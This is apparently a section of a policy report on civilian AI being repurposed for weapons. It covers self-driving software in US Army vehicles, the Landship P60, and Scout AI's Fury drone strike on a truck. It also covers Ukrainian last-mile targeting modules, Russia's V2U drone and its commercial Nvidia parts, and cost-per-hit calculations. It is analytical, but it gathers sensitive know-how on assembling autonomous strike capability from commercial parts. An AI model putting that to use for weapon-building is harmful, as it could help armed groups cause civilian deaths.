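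Nobody made any of these molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) says the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it can then produce, but not that any particular new molecule is toxic. King's College London's own summary calls the 40,000 molecules highly toxic, but for the new ones toxicity was only a prediction. The researchers also did not show that anyone could manufacture the new molecules, keep them stable or use them as weapons. They did warn that many companies make chemicals to order and that this business was poorly regulated.

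As described in the previous section, a usable weapon requires design, production and delivery. The experiment produced only candidate designs, but these matter if design was the step holding someone back.

A safety feature made this harmful use possible. The company had put a toxicity predictor into its program to keep patients safe, but a predictor accurate enough to help the program avoid poisons can also help it find them. Removing the predictor would have prevented this misuse but made the program worse at designing safe medicines. Boulanin and colleagues judge that many, if not most, peaceful AI applications can serve harmful ends.

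A program is easy to reverse in this way when it calculates some harm explicitly and a user can edit the score. A driving network that has only learned to imitate human drivers may have no separate number for danger, and so no sign to change. Someone would then have to retrain it with new examples or a new score, which is more work.

### How much work "just" leaves out

Russell passed over most of an integrator's work by using the word "just". The integrator needs data suited to the new task, matching interfaces, tests under realistic conditions, and people who understand both halves of the system. There is a good case that this work is the hard part.

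American experience supports the view that separately built systems are not trivial to combine. The Pentagon first encouraged open interfaces for weapon electronics about 30 years before GAO's review, which still found patchy use. The Air Force has a compulsory standard and software that runs on flying aircraft, yet it has planned two six-month rounds of competition before it chooses a main software supplier for the first batch, which it expects to do by summer 2027. The Pentagon says it needs the Orchestrator programme because capable vehicles alone will not give its forces an advantage, which suggests that combining them takes substantial work.

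Harris, by contrast, combined two programs in a day, mainly because the result did not have to work as well. His program managed about two frames a second, and the cars flickered in and out of view, which was fine for an art project. An air force needs software that works in bad weather and under jamming, does not attack its own side and passes legal review. Most of the time and money goes into this reliability. An armed group that doesn't mind if half its attempts fail, or who gets hurt when they do, can skip much of the testing, so the difficulty of integration is less of a barrier to it.

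As of 2026, general-purpose models have reduced the work of matching interfaces more than any other part of the process, because it largely consists of reading documentation and writing code, which AI agents now do well. An agent could probably write the connecting code for a project like Harris's in a fraction of a day. General models also make up for some missing expertise. An engineer who knows drones but not computer vision can ask a model to explain an unfamiliar program and find out why it fails. Models help less when the relevant knowledge is secret or comes only from experience in the field.

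Some data have become cheaper to produce. A general model that understands images can draft labels for thousands of pictures for people to correct, but it cannot provide real recordings from a sensor that nobody has flown over the relevant terrain. Field testing has probably changed least. Developers can remove many errors in simulation, but they still have to test the machine outdoors to learn how mud, smoke and a lost radio link affect it.

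Russell's "just" was therefore a considerable understatement in 2015, and it is less of one now. It is most accurate for software that only has to work in a demonstration and least accurate for a weapon that an army can depend on.

### Whether one general model could make combining unnecessary

A single model that can recognise a truck it was never specially trained to find, plan a route and write its own connecting code does several jobs that used to require separate products. This reduces the need to combine specialised parts but does not remove it. The largest models need more computing power than a small drone can carry, and a drone that depends on a remote server has the communication problem described above, so small specialised detectors are likely to remain useful. Building a physical system also still requires joining the model to hardware such as a camera, an engine or a weapon.

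General models also give people new reasons to combine systems. Schiestle and Imbrie describe a cycle in which developers build systems around a new model, and the best of those systems then become part of later models. Their examples show that both steps happen, but not which is faster. The coordinating model is an example of the first step, since its usefulness depends on having other machines to direct.

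A general model that replaced only some of the components would still change what regulators need to control. Suppose one general model, m, could supply the driving, the target recognition and the integration skill. The rule {d, r, w, i} → f would still hold, but m and a remotely operated weapon, w, would be enough to reach f, so {m, w} would be a minimal unsafe set. Restricting specialised driving or recognition software would not prevent this combination. Regulators would have to restrict m or the weapon, and if m were an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, they could restrict only the weapon.

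## Driverless-car software in military vehicles

Armies and defence companies already use driverless-vehicle software, mostly to move people and supplies, and a few projects connect it to weapons. Armies announce contracts and reporters follow them up, but most accounts of how well the machines work come from the companies selling them.

### Self-driving cars on Army bases

The US military owns more than 150,000 "non-tactical" vehicles, the ordinary cars, vans and trucks that carry people and goods around its bases. In May 2026 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, offered up to $30 million in prizes for self-driving replacements. They stressed that they wanted technology consumers already use (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and the Army Launch Driverless Cars Prize Challenge*, 2026).

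The Defense Innovation Unit's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)* sets out entry rules that kept the contest close to the civilian market. Companies had to start from a widely available car, van or pickup that could drive on paved and well-kept dirt roads, with a remote operator to help in unusual situations. The vehicles did not need off-road ability. Companies could enter with driver assistance that a person still has to supervise, provided they had a credible path to driverless operation within two years. The organisers refused to consider driving software by itself, so the companies, not the Army, had to integrate it with a vehicle.

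Five entrants reached the trials at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) lists them as Applied Intuition, Perrone Robotics, Bot Auto and two partnerships, Forterra with May Mobility and Overland AI with Gatik. Each partnership pairs a company that mainly equips armed forces with a civilian transport company. May Mobility runs driverless ride services, and Gatik runs driverless delivery trucks. Forterra says its technology includes a control system that shows commanders a live map of every vehicle, and that soldiers will order rides through an app. It is less clear how the partners divide the driving software between them.

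The vehicles reached Fort Benning on 4 November 2026. Human drivers are first mapping the approved routes, which exclude the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. The software will then drive with a safety driver aboard, and later without one. People decide where the vehicles may go and who may summon them, while the software handles the driving. The trial does not involve weapons or finding targets.

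The trial's connection to combat is indirect, and it is not a weapons programme in disguise. The problem the organisers describe is mundane: most of these cars stand idle for 22 or 23 hours a day. But Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said at the launch that there was "a massive push to employ autonomy for warfighting" and that soldiers would start getting used to the technology at their home bases. Forterra and Overland AI, which also sell to combat units, may learn something from their civilian partners.

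### Infantry vehicles that drive themselves

Forterra and Overland AI were already working on vehicles for use closer to the front line. In August 2025 the Army signed agreements with them and a third company, Scout AI, to fit commercial driving software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, light open trucks that GM Defense builds to carry soldiers. The agreements were worth about $15.5 million in total. The Army's announcement, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025), said that soldiers would evaluate the prototypes in May 2026.

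Each company was to integrate its own version. Forterra (2025) planned to put its AutoDrive software on four trucks, with a way for soldiers to intervene and connections for other companies' equipment. Overland AI would install its Overdrive software and a hardware unit called Spark, then hand the trucks to a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division for six months of testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps three companies to take ISVs unmanned*.

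Within a month, the Army changed the plan to let the companies choose their own vehicles, citing "the changing technology environment." An industry source quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs* attributed the change to "underlying deficiencies" that made the truck a poor candidate for self-driving, potential safety risks, and contracts that paid too little.

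By August 2026 the Army had changed its plans again. Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026) reported that it had stopped using the infantry trucks and was testing off-road software only on the MRZR, a small all-terrain vehicle from Polaris, which had supplied 12. Michael Rose, chief technology officer of the Army's autonomy office, said that using the same vehicle would let the Army compare the companies' software properly. He would not explain why the Army had dropped the infantry truck or say whose software was on the new vehicles, although Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI all said they were still in the programme. The Army does not appear to have published any results from the evaluation it planned for May.

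Applied Intuition, the Silicon Valley company in the base trial, makes the same task sound much easier. Its *Physical AI Built for Modern Defense* claims that the company turned a "bare-bones" Infantry Squad Vehicle into a fully autonomous one in 10 days and paired it with a Humvee serving as a mobile command post. The company is the only source for this claim, and "fully autonomous" could mean anything from following a dirt track to crossing a forest at night. Even if the claim is true, the Army's slow progress could still make sense, because an army wants to know how often a vehicle gets stuck or hits someone before giving it to an infantry squad.

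Driving off-road is also a different skill from driving in a city. Software for city streets can rely on maps, lane markings and traffic rules, while software for open country has to judge whether the grass ahead hides a ditch. Miller said in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) that some suppliers were very good at one and some at the other. So the "commercial" software in this programme is not simply robotaxi software put in a military vehicle. Forterra describes itself as a provider of autonomous systems for defence, and Rose presented the current tests as a continuation of RACER, a project in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded off-road driving software for Army and Marine Corps vehicles.

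Miller also said the Army planned to organise its ground autonomy work by mission, including reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, "autonomous strike" and "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles). The Army thus expects to use self-driving vehicles in attacks, although the list does not show how much of an attack software would control.

The purchases so far are more modest. In March 2026, Forterra, Overland AI and a third company tried their software on Polaris vehicles for carrying supplies, scouting and evacuating casualties, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany*. In August, the U.S. Army chose Forterra and Overland AI as two of six suppliers of robots to resupply frontline troops, but an assessment is still to come.

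The Marine Corps has moved beyond prototypes and awarded Overland AI a production contract for about a dozen autonomous ground vehicles (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). The vehicles will first carry supplies for MADIS, a mobile counter-drone weapon, and are not meant to replace its launch vehicle. Overland AI's chief executive, Byron Boots, said "We may build on it from there."

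The most substantial figures on wartime use come from Forterra, which says that Ukrainian forces have used the 105 Lancer vehicles it delivered for more than 1,400 supply missions and 88 casualty evacuations. The company's own figures don't show how much of each journey the vehicles drove unaided. They describe repeated use under fire, which no other case here matches, and all of it is logistics.

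### The P60

In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco showed an uncrewed military vehicle at an exhibition in Abu Dhabi. Landship, a Chinese autonomous-driving company, calls the vehicle the P60 and says it combines Landship's civilian self-driving software with language models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Asia Times noticed in exhibition footage that the vehicle on Norinco's stand had a different name, CS/VP16B.

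By its maker's account, this is the most literal example of driverless-car software in a military machine. However, the software's developers could hardly have been surprised by its military use, unlike a civilian developer whose work is adapted by strangers. The team that founded Landship also founded IDriverPlus, a self-driving company, and the two companies sell their products under the same brand. In October 2024, IDriverPlus agreed with a Norinco subsidiary to develop all-terrain rescue vehicles.

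DeepSeek's position is harder to judge. It publishes open-weight models, so Landship could have used one without asking. Reuters asked DeepSeek and Norinco about their military work for an investigation that the Taipei Times carried in October 2025, and neither replied. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but was describing the company generally, not its role in this vehicle.

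It is also unclear what the language model did. Landship says that the combination improved information processing and decision-making in complex environments, which could describe anything from interpreting a spoken order to choosing a route. The dates give some reason to doubt this claim. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, four weeks before the exhibition opened. A white paper that Landship prepared with Huawei's vehicle-computing business still listed running R1 on Huawei's system, for language understanding and "assisted decision-making", as a goal for March. Landship may have used an earlier DeepSeek model or a different computer in the P60. If it did neither, the language model was probably a late addition to a vehicle that could already drive.

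The white paper also set goals for testing DeepSeek-powered drones in September and using them to identify camouflaged targets in December. Landship also promotes its technology for finding targets in satellite images. These plans show what the company wanted to sell, but they do not establish that the P60 had any of these capabilities.

Reuters described the P60 as capable of autonomous "combat-support operations" at 50 kilometres an hour. Combat support can mean carrying ammunition or scouting ahead, and neither Reuters nor Asia Times described the vehicle choosing or attacking a target. It is not known which decisions its operator makes. Reuters noted that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons. It could not establish whether all the military AI products in the documents it reviewed had been built. A P60 was displayed on a stand, but the only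 evidence of its performance comes from the people selling it.

### Putting weapons on the vehicles

Applied Intuition shows how close the civilian and military markets now are. The company says that 18 of the world's 20 largest carmakers use its products. In 2022 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit chose it to provide a platform for developing and testing software for a robotic combat vehicle.

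In February 2025 Applied Intuition bought EpiSci, which makes AI software for uncrewed aircraft, for tracking ships and for satellites that follow missiles. Albon, who reported on the purchase, notes that the Air Force used EpiSci's software to stage the first dogfights between an F-16 and the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet. Applied Intuition's chief executive, Qasar Younis, said the company had worked mostly on land vehicles and wanted to expand into the air, the sea and space.

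Buying a company does not itself connect its programs to the buyer's, but it removes several of the obstacles that outside integrators face, because the new owner has the source code and can ask the engineers how it works. A company that owns both the driving software and the tracking software is also well placed to foresee what they could do together, which weakens any later claim of ignorance.

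Ten months later, Applied Intuition announced a plan to combine its software with a weapon system. Applied Intuition and SNC's *SNC and Applied Intuition Forge Alliance to Fast-track Battlefield Autonomy* (2025) proposes a self-driving version of the mobile air defences made by SNC, an aerospace and defence company. Applied Intuition would supply the vehicle's operating system, off-road driving software and mission-control software. SNC would supply the air defence system, which it says is already proven in operation. The companies say they aim to keep people out of danger and reduce the number of people needed.

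The companies wrote that such systems "can now be built", so this is a plan, not a test. They did not say who would authorise a shot. This matters more for air defence than for most weapons, because incoming drones leave little time for approval, and the companies advertise shorter response times as a benefit. If the air-defence system could fire by itself, it would already contain target recognition and a weapon, and the driving software would supply the third part of Russell's combination. The result would still differ from the machine Russell feared, because it would mainly wait for aircraft instead of driving off to look for people.

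Other vehicles already combine self-driving software with a weapon, but without target recognition. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* reports that Forterra supplies the self-driving software for ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed missile-launching vehicle that Oshkosh was producing for the Marine Corps. Mobility Engineering's *How Forterra Is Enabling Modular Military Vehicle Autonomy* (2026) describes two more Forterra projects, a second launcher with Oshkosh and Raytheon and a self-driving armoured vehicle with BAE Systems. Overland AI's software runs on Textron's Ripsaw M5, a robotic combat vehicle. The published purpose of the software in all of these vehicles is to drive them.

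Forterra has also exhibited a vehicle carrying a Kongsberg remote weapon station, a gun mount that an operator can aim and fire from a distance. When FW MAG asked about adding counter-drone equipment to ground robots, Forterra's Pat Acox said that a company could get the equipment "talking to a vehicle in a few weeks" and that "the hard part is everything after that". One difficulty is that these vehicles were not designed to carry a radar and a weapon, so power and space run short. This admission is more convincing because Acox sells such vehicles and has reason to make the work sound manageable.

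### Scout AI's strike on a truck

Scout AI has given the most advanced public demonstration. In February 2026 it released a video of its Fury system directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. Scout AI (2026) says it used real machines, without a script or manual control. Its announcement mentions a target vehicle and a "battle damage assessment" but no explosion. TechSpot, citing an interview that chief executive Colby Adcock gave to *Wired*, reports that a drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

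The two accounts appear to describe the same test, and the sequence here combines them. Someone entered an order. Scout AI's example is to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation. A coordinating model with more than 100 billion parameters turned the order into a plan and divided the work among smaller models, of about 10 billion parameters each, on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models then sent commands to the software that drove and flew the machines. The ground vehicle went to its waypoint and released the drones. When one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the other machines. A drone struck the truck and detonated its charge, and the system assessed the damage.

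Scout AI built Fury by retraining general models, of the kind that power chatbots, to plan missions and interpret data from the machines' sensors. The company says Fury reads each machine's documentation and writes commands in the format the machine accepts, leaving the machine's own software unchanged. If that works as described, a drone's maker need not cooperate with Scout AI, or even know that Fury is sending commands to its drone. New Atlas adds that Fury can use off-the-shelf components and relies mainly on simple cameras, not radar or lidar.

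On the role of people, the accounts differ:

| | Scout AI's account | TechSpot's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the mission | A commander states an objective | Someone enters a command |
| Approval of the plan | The commander approves it before Fury acts | Not mentioned |
| The strike | Fury "autonomously sequences follow-on actions" | A drone receives "computational clearance" to detonate |
| People's role during the mission | An operator stays "in the loop for supervision" | No real-time human intervention |

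Both accounts can be true. A commander could approve the whole plan at the start, then watch it unfold without touching the controls again. The accounts would then differ only in emphasis, with the company stressing the approval and TechSpot the hands-off strike. But Scout AI's wording blurs the difference between approving an attack and supervising it. Specialists usually say that a person is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot attack until that person approves the attack, and "on the loop" when the person supervises and can call it off. An operator who is in the loop "for supervision" sounds much more like someone on the loop. Neither account establishes whether anyone had to confirm that the drone had found the right truck.

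Whether Fury counts as an autonomous weapon system depends on that missing detail. If the commander picked out the truck and approved the strike, one could argue that a person selected the target, but the commander chose only a description, and software decided which object matched it. This hardly matters on a test range with one blue truck, but the software's match determines who is killed when there are three on a road, or when another truck has parked in the intended one's place. An approval given before the drones took off could not correct a wrong match unless someone was watching closely and had time to stop the attack.

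It is also unclear what the system would do with a vaguer order, or with a target it should not attack. Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer, said the software is designed to follow defined rules of engagement, and the company says its safeguards reflect US defence rules and the Geneva Conventions. Neither account describes Fury refusing an order or abandoning an attack, which would test those safeguards better than hitting a truck. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the United States needs to deploy AI in defence to stay competitive, but warned that it is hard to verify that models like these behave reliably and securely.

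Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. Investors still put $100 million into the company when it was 18 months old, according to Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare*. By then it had 34 employees and $11 million in Pentagon contracts, and had carried out what the site called an "autonomous end-to-end strike mission".

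### How far the cases bear out Russell's prediction

Russell was right that integrators could combine these functions. Fury's test covered everything from finding a target to destroying it, using machines that a small start-up could assemble. The US government has also worked on combining them. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a DARPA experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

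The route differed somewhat from the one Russell described. The self-driving cars at Fort Benning come directly from the civilian industry and have nothing to do with weapons. The launcher vehicles run driving software from a company that specialises in defence. Fury, which did attack a target, draws more on chatbot technology than on robotaxi technology. The P60 is the only finished vehicle here that supposedly combines civilian driving software with a model that helps make military decisions, and outsiders know the least about it. Civilian self-driving has probably helped the military projects less directly, through cheaper sensors, trained engineers and development tools like Applied Intuition's, but these cases provide no way to measure how much.

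None of them closely resembles Russell's scenario either, in which a machine hunts people through a city. They took place on mapped base roads, in open country, at a trade fair and on a test site with a stationary truck. A city adds crowds, blocked streets, civilians who look like combatants, and combatants who try to blend in.

One successful strike is also very weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 5% of the time, a tester would need about 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That calculation assumes that the trials are independent and the conditions resemble those of real use. Companies can also choose which runs to publish, so their videos could overstate what armed forces can do. But armed forces keep some of their work secret, so the public record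 could just as easily understate it.

Army officials' comments suggest that the integration is unfinished. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, an Army official named Gibbs complains that the service wrote requirements for particular platforms but left out "the integration rules" between them. As a result, soldiers operate uncrewed systems one at a time instead of as a connected force.

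A determined buyer can close that gap, and the military is making this easier by buying vehicles to carry supplies first. If a commander later wants to mount a weapon on one, the driving software, the maintenance crews and the soldiers' trust will already be in place. The Marine Corps could mount weapons on the vehicles it has on order from Overland AI, and the driving software might not need to change.

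## Strike drones built from commercial parts and open-source software

Ukrainian companies add autonomy to machines that already work, much as the ground-vehicle companies do, but for far less money and during a war. They usually start with an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Jammers, hills and buildings can cut the drone's radio link, often during the last few hundred metres, and the drone then usually misses. Ukraine's drone makers turned to AI largely to solve that problem.

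The most detailed public account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Kateryna Bondar wrote it mainly from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

### Autonomy sold as modules

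The software mainly handles target recognition, navigation and the final approach. Navigation software compares camera images with stored satellite and terrain images to locate the drone without GPS. After the pilot confirms a target, "last-mile" navigation takes over and flies the drone into it.

Companies sell these functions as modules, small computers that come with the software installed and sometimes with a camera. Most are smaller than a bar of soap, and the same module can be fitted to FPV drones of different sizes, a ground vehicle or a gun turret. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a last-mile module that costs about $50 to $100, and dozens of drone manufacturers have integrated it. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

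The maker of a module does much of the difficult integration work once, then sells the result to people who could not have done that work.

Integrating these parts still takes some work. ZIR System makes a module that recognises targets and adds some navigation. It offers presets for common quadcopters, but each new drone model needs manual adjustment, and integration takes from several weeks to a month. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes camera-based navigation for Ukrainian drones, described his neural network in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* as "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". But once a manufacturer has adapted one model, it can build thousands of copies.

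The Fourth Law plans to reach full autonomy by adding functions one at a time. It started with last-mile navigation and plans to add automatic bomb release, automatic target-finding, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing, in that order. The company hopes that a pilot will eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. No single addition clearly turns a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous weapon system, so a regulator who assessed each module separately would have no obvious point at which to halt development.

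### Borrowed software and battlefield data

Much of the software began as civilian work. Ukrainian engineers use open-source computer-vision frameworks and existing vision models because expensive custom software makes little sense for a drone that flies once. ZIR trained its recognition model on open-source data and uses an open-source autopilot.

The models are small, partly because they have to run on cheap chips. Small models can also be better. The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that analyses drone footage, found that several specialised models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for all footage.

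Training data can quickly go out of date. In 2022 the team trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside the main roads that Russian columns were using. When the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, the footage and the models became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video. Volunteers and private companies helped label it. The team also built a separate test set, with images that might show a tank in different colours, hidden in bushes or under a net. Vetted companies can now train their own models on selected footage inside a protected system.

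Some of the borrowed technology was first used in consumer products and entertainment. Skydio, an American drone maker, developed object tracking for consumer drones in 2014, and early users filmed athletes with it. The company later adapted it to recognise military targets and has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Respeecher, which generated artificial voices for Hollywood, helped build a network of microphones that identifies incoming drones and missiles by their sound. Both companies chose to repurpose their own technology.

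Russia develops drones in a similar way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes civilian engineers and volunteers who experiment in garages. Once a design has worked in battle, the state pays to standardise and mass-produce it. With small changes to the airframe and new software, one design can serve as an attack drone, a scout or a cargo carrier. Russian developers also adapt open-weight models for government and military use, including Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. The companies that have integrated AI most successfully sell to both civilian and military customers, which gives them more data and more chances to test.

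### What the modules do to hit rates and costs

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. They are well placed to know, but some work for companies in the industry, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of flights.

The figures are also not quite consistent. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, but a rise from 10% to 70% is sevenfold, and "three to four" is right only at the top of the range of starting rates. Frontline operators also told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, describes a rise from 30–50% to about 80%, a gain of 1.6 to 2.7 times.

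The starting point matters because it determines who benefits. If each drone flies once and hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. With c as the price of the drone and m as the price of the module:

cost per hit = (c + m) / p

Suppose a drone costs $500 and a module $100. A pilot who hits 15% of the time without the module spends about $3,300 on drones per hit. If the module raises the rate to 75%, that falls to $800, including the module. For a pilot who already hits half the time, reaching the same rate lowers spending per hit only from $1,000 to $800. These figures leave out warheads, crews and the cost of integration, but they are consistent with CSIS's finding that one or two drones can now often do what took eight or nine.

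So the module helps unskilled pilots most. Soldiers can learn its autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes extensive practice. This greatly helps an army that is short of trained pilots, and it would help an armed group with none even more, if the group could get the modules.

The definition of success is also vague. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the part that would destroy it. It is unclear whether the success rate covers all drones that take off or only those that lock on. One Ukrainian manufacturer, quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), said that forces struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision close enough to a target. If, for example, 60% of drones get close enough to lock on and 80% of those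 hit, the success rate is 80% from lock-on but 48% from take-off.

Sources also disagree about the range at which drones can recognise targets. CSIS reports that it has increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. The manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both could be right if they are describing different cameras. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that locking on often depends on how many pixels the target fills, and good optics are expensive.

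CSIS found that people still decided what to attack and could override the drone. But the override needs a radio link, and the module is designed to keep working when that link fails. Once a drone has locked on in heavy jamming, nobody can call it back. At 100 kilometres an hour it covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian to walk into the frame. Each increase in range makes that period longer.

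### The V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a strike drone that Russian forces were using on the Sumy front. The agency said the drone's key feature was the ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It assumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

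The V2U's computer was a commercial minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop, containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Most of the other parts, including the engine, were Chinese, but the image sensor came from Sony. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes the Jetson Orin as a compact computer designed for robotics and other civilian uses. Nvidia said the modules recovered from Russian drones were consumer-grade products of the kind it sells to students, developers and start-ups.

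Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant parts from Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese companies supplied less than 9%. China's role looks smaller here than in the intelligence agency's account mostly because Bondar included only processors, memory, sensors and similar parts, while the agency described the whole aircraft. Russia could evidently still get the American electronics despite sanctions and export controls.

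It is harder to establish whether the V2U selects targets without an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, based on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones and on how the drones behaved. Ukrainian analysts found enough computing power for the task and no communication parts for an operator to use. The drones flew through jamming, appeared to choose targets independently, and worked in groups with visual markings that seemed to help them coordinate.

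The absence of communication parts would be strong evidence, but it conflicts with the agency's earlier description. According to Hubina, the V2U had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which would let an operator fly it over the mobile phone network. Russia may have built more than one version, or removed the modem later. A modem does not prove that anyone was flying the drone, but as long as some V2Us could receive instructions, an attack by one of them does not show whether a person chose the target. Even a drone with no radio might be attacking a target that someone chose before launch, by loading a location or a picture of a particular vehicle. Only the drone's software or flight records could show how the target was chosen.

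The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, described what is probably the same drone, without naming it, a week before the agency's disclosure. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six with different-coloured wings. The drone reportedly needed no operator's permission for the final strike. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk that October, and Bondar writes that Russia has continued to use the drone despite civilian casualties.

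If the assessment described as "likely" is correct, Russia built an autonomous weapon system around a computer that a robotics student could buy. The computer's supplier had no particular reason to foresee that use.

### Whether the battlefield revolution has arrived

The Institute for the Study of War titled its 2025 paper "The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet", which was a fair judgement when it appeared. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, and the ones they had were unreliable. In one video, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies were putting more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, an old idea that defeats jamming without AI. Ukraine also lacked money, computing power and specialists.

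According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The purchase equals about 0.5% of that total, but the number in service was probably lower because the 10,000 figure counts drones Ukraine had begun buying.

AI drones have since become much more common, so the 2025 judgement is out of date on this point. Euromaidan Press found that navigation, object recognition and targeting assistance were each being used more at the front. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), a newsletter report from July, describes heavy attacks by autonomous drones on Russian supply lines. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in October that both sides were using AI-powered drones.

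It is difficult to say how far out of date the 10,000 figure is, because there appears to be no public figure for 2026. The most quoted recent statistic comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, who said that drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). It does not help here because it includes every drone that a pilot flies by hand from start to finish.

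Experts disagree about whether drones that choose their own targets exist yet. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was "still missing". But a developer in the same article, who builds drones for the National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a weapon counts as existing once it works or only once an army relies on it.

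Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report on what may have been an early attack by autonomous drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that two years earlier, ten autonomous quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. If this is true, it happened before CSIS found that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. But it was a single test, and the account comes from one manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Because the drones were told to destroy everything, the software also did not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is the hardest part of the problem.

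Poor reliability is probably what holds armies back. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that good pilots spotted. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that the company's model identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty. However, the scores Hipp displayed were the model's own confidence in each answer, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Russia has also repainted aircraft and covered them with tyres so that they no longer resemble the images stored in a drone's memory.

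So far, the large change has been in how drones reach targets that people choose. That change may matter less to the course of the war than headlines suggest. A speaker in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, credited Ukraine's improved position partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them well with infantry and artillery. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

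### Makers who object

The Chinese company DJI objects to the arming of its drones, so it is an obvious test of what an unwilling manufacturer can do. Its Mavic is among the most common drones in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers call it the "iPhone of drones" because it stabilises itself and automates much of the flying. They use it mainly unmodified, for short reconnaissance flights at low altitude, and artillery or a drone made by someone else can then attack what it finds.

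Objections to arming the Mavic don't apply to using it for reconnaissance, because the operator doesn't have to attach anything. Inspecting a trench takes much the same flying as inspecting a roof. Even if DJI tried to make its drones harder to arm, they would still be useful for finding people.

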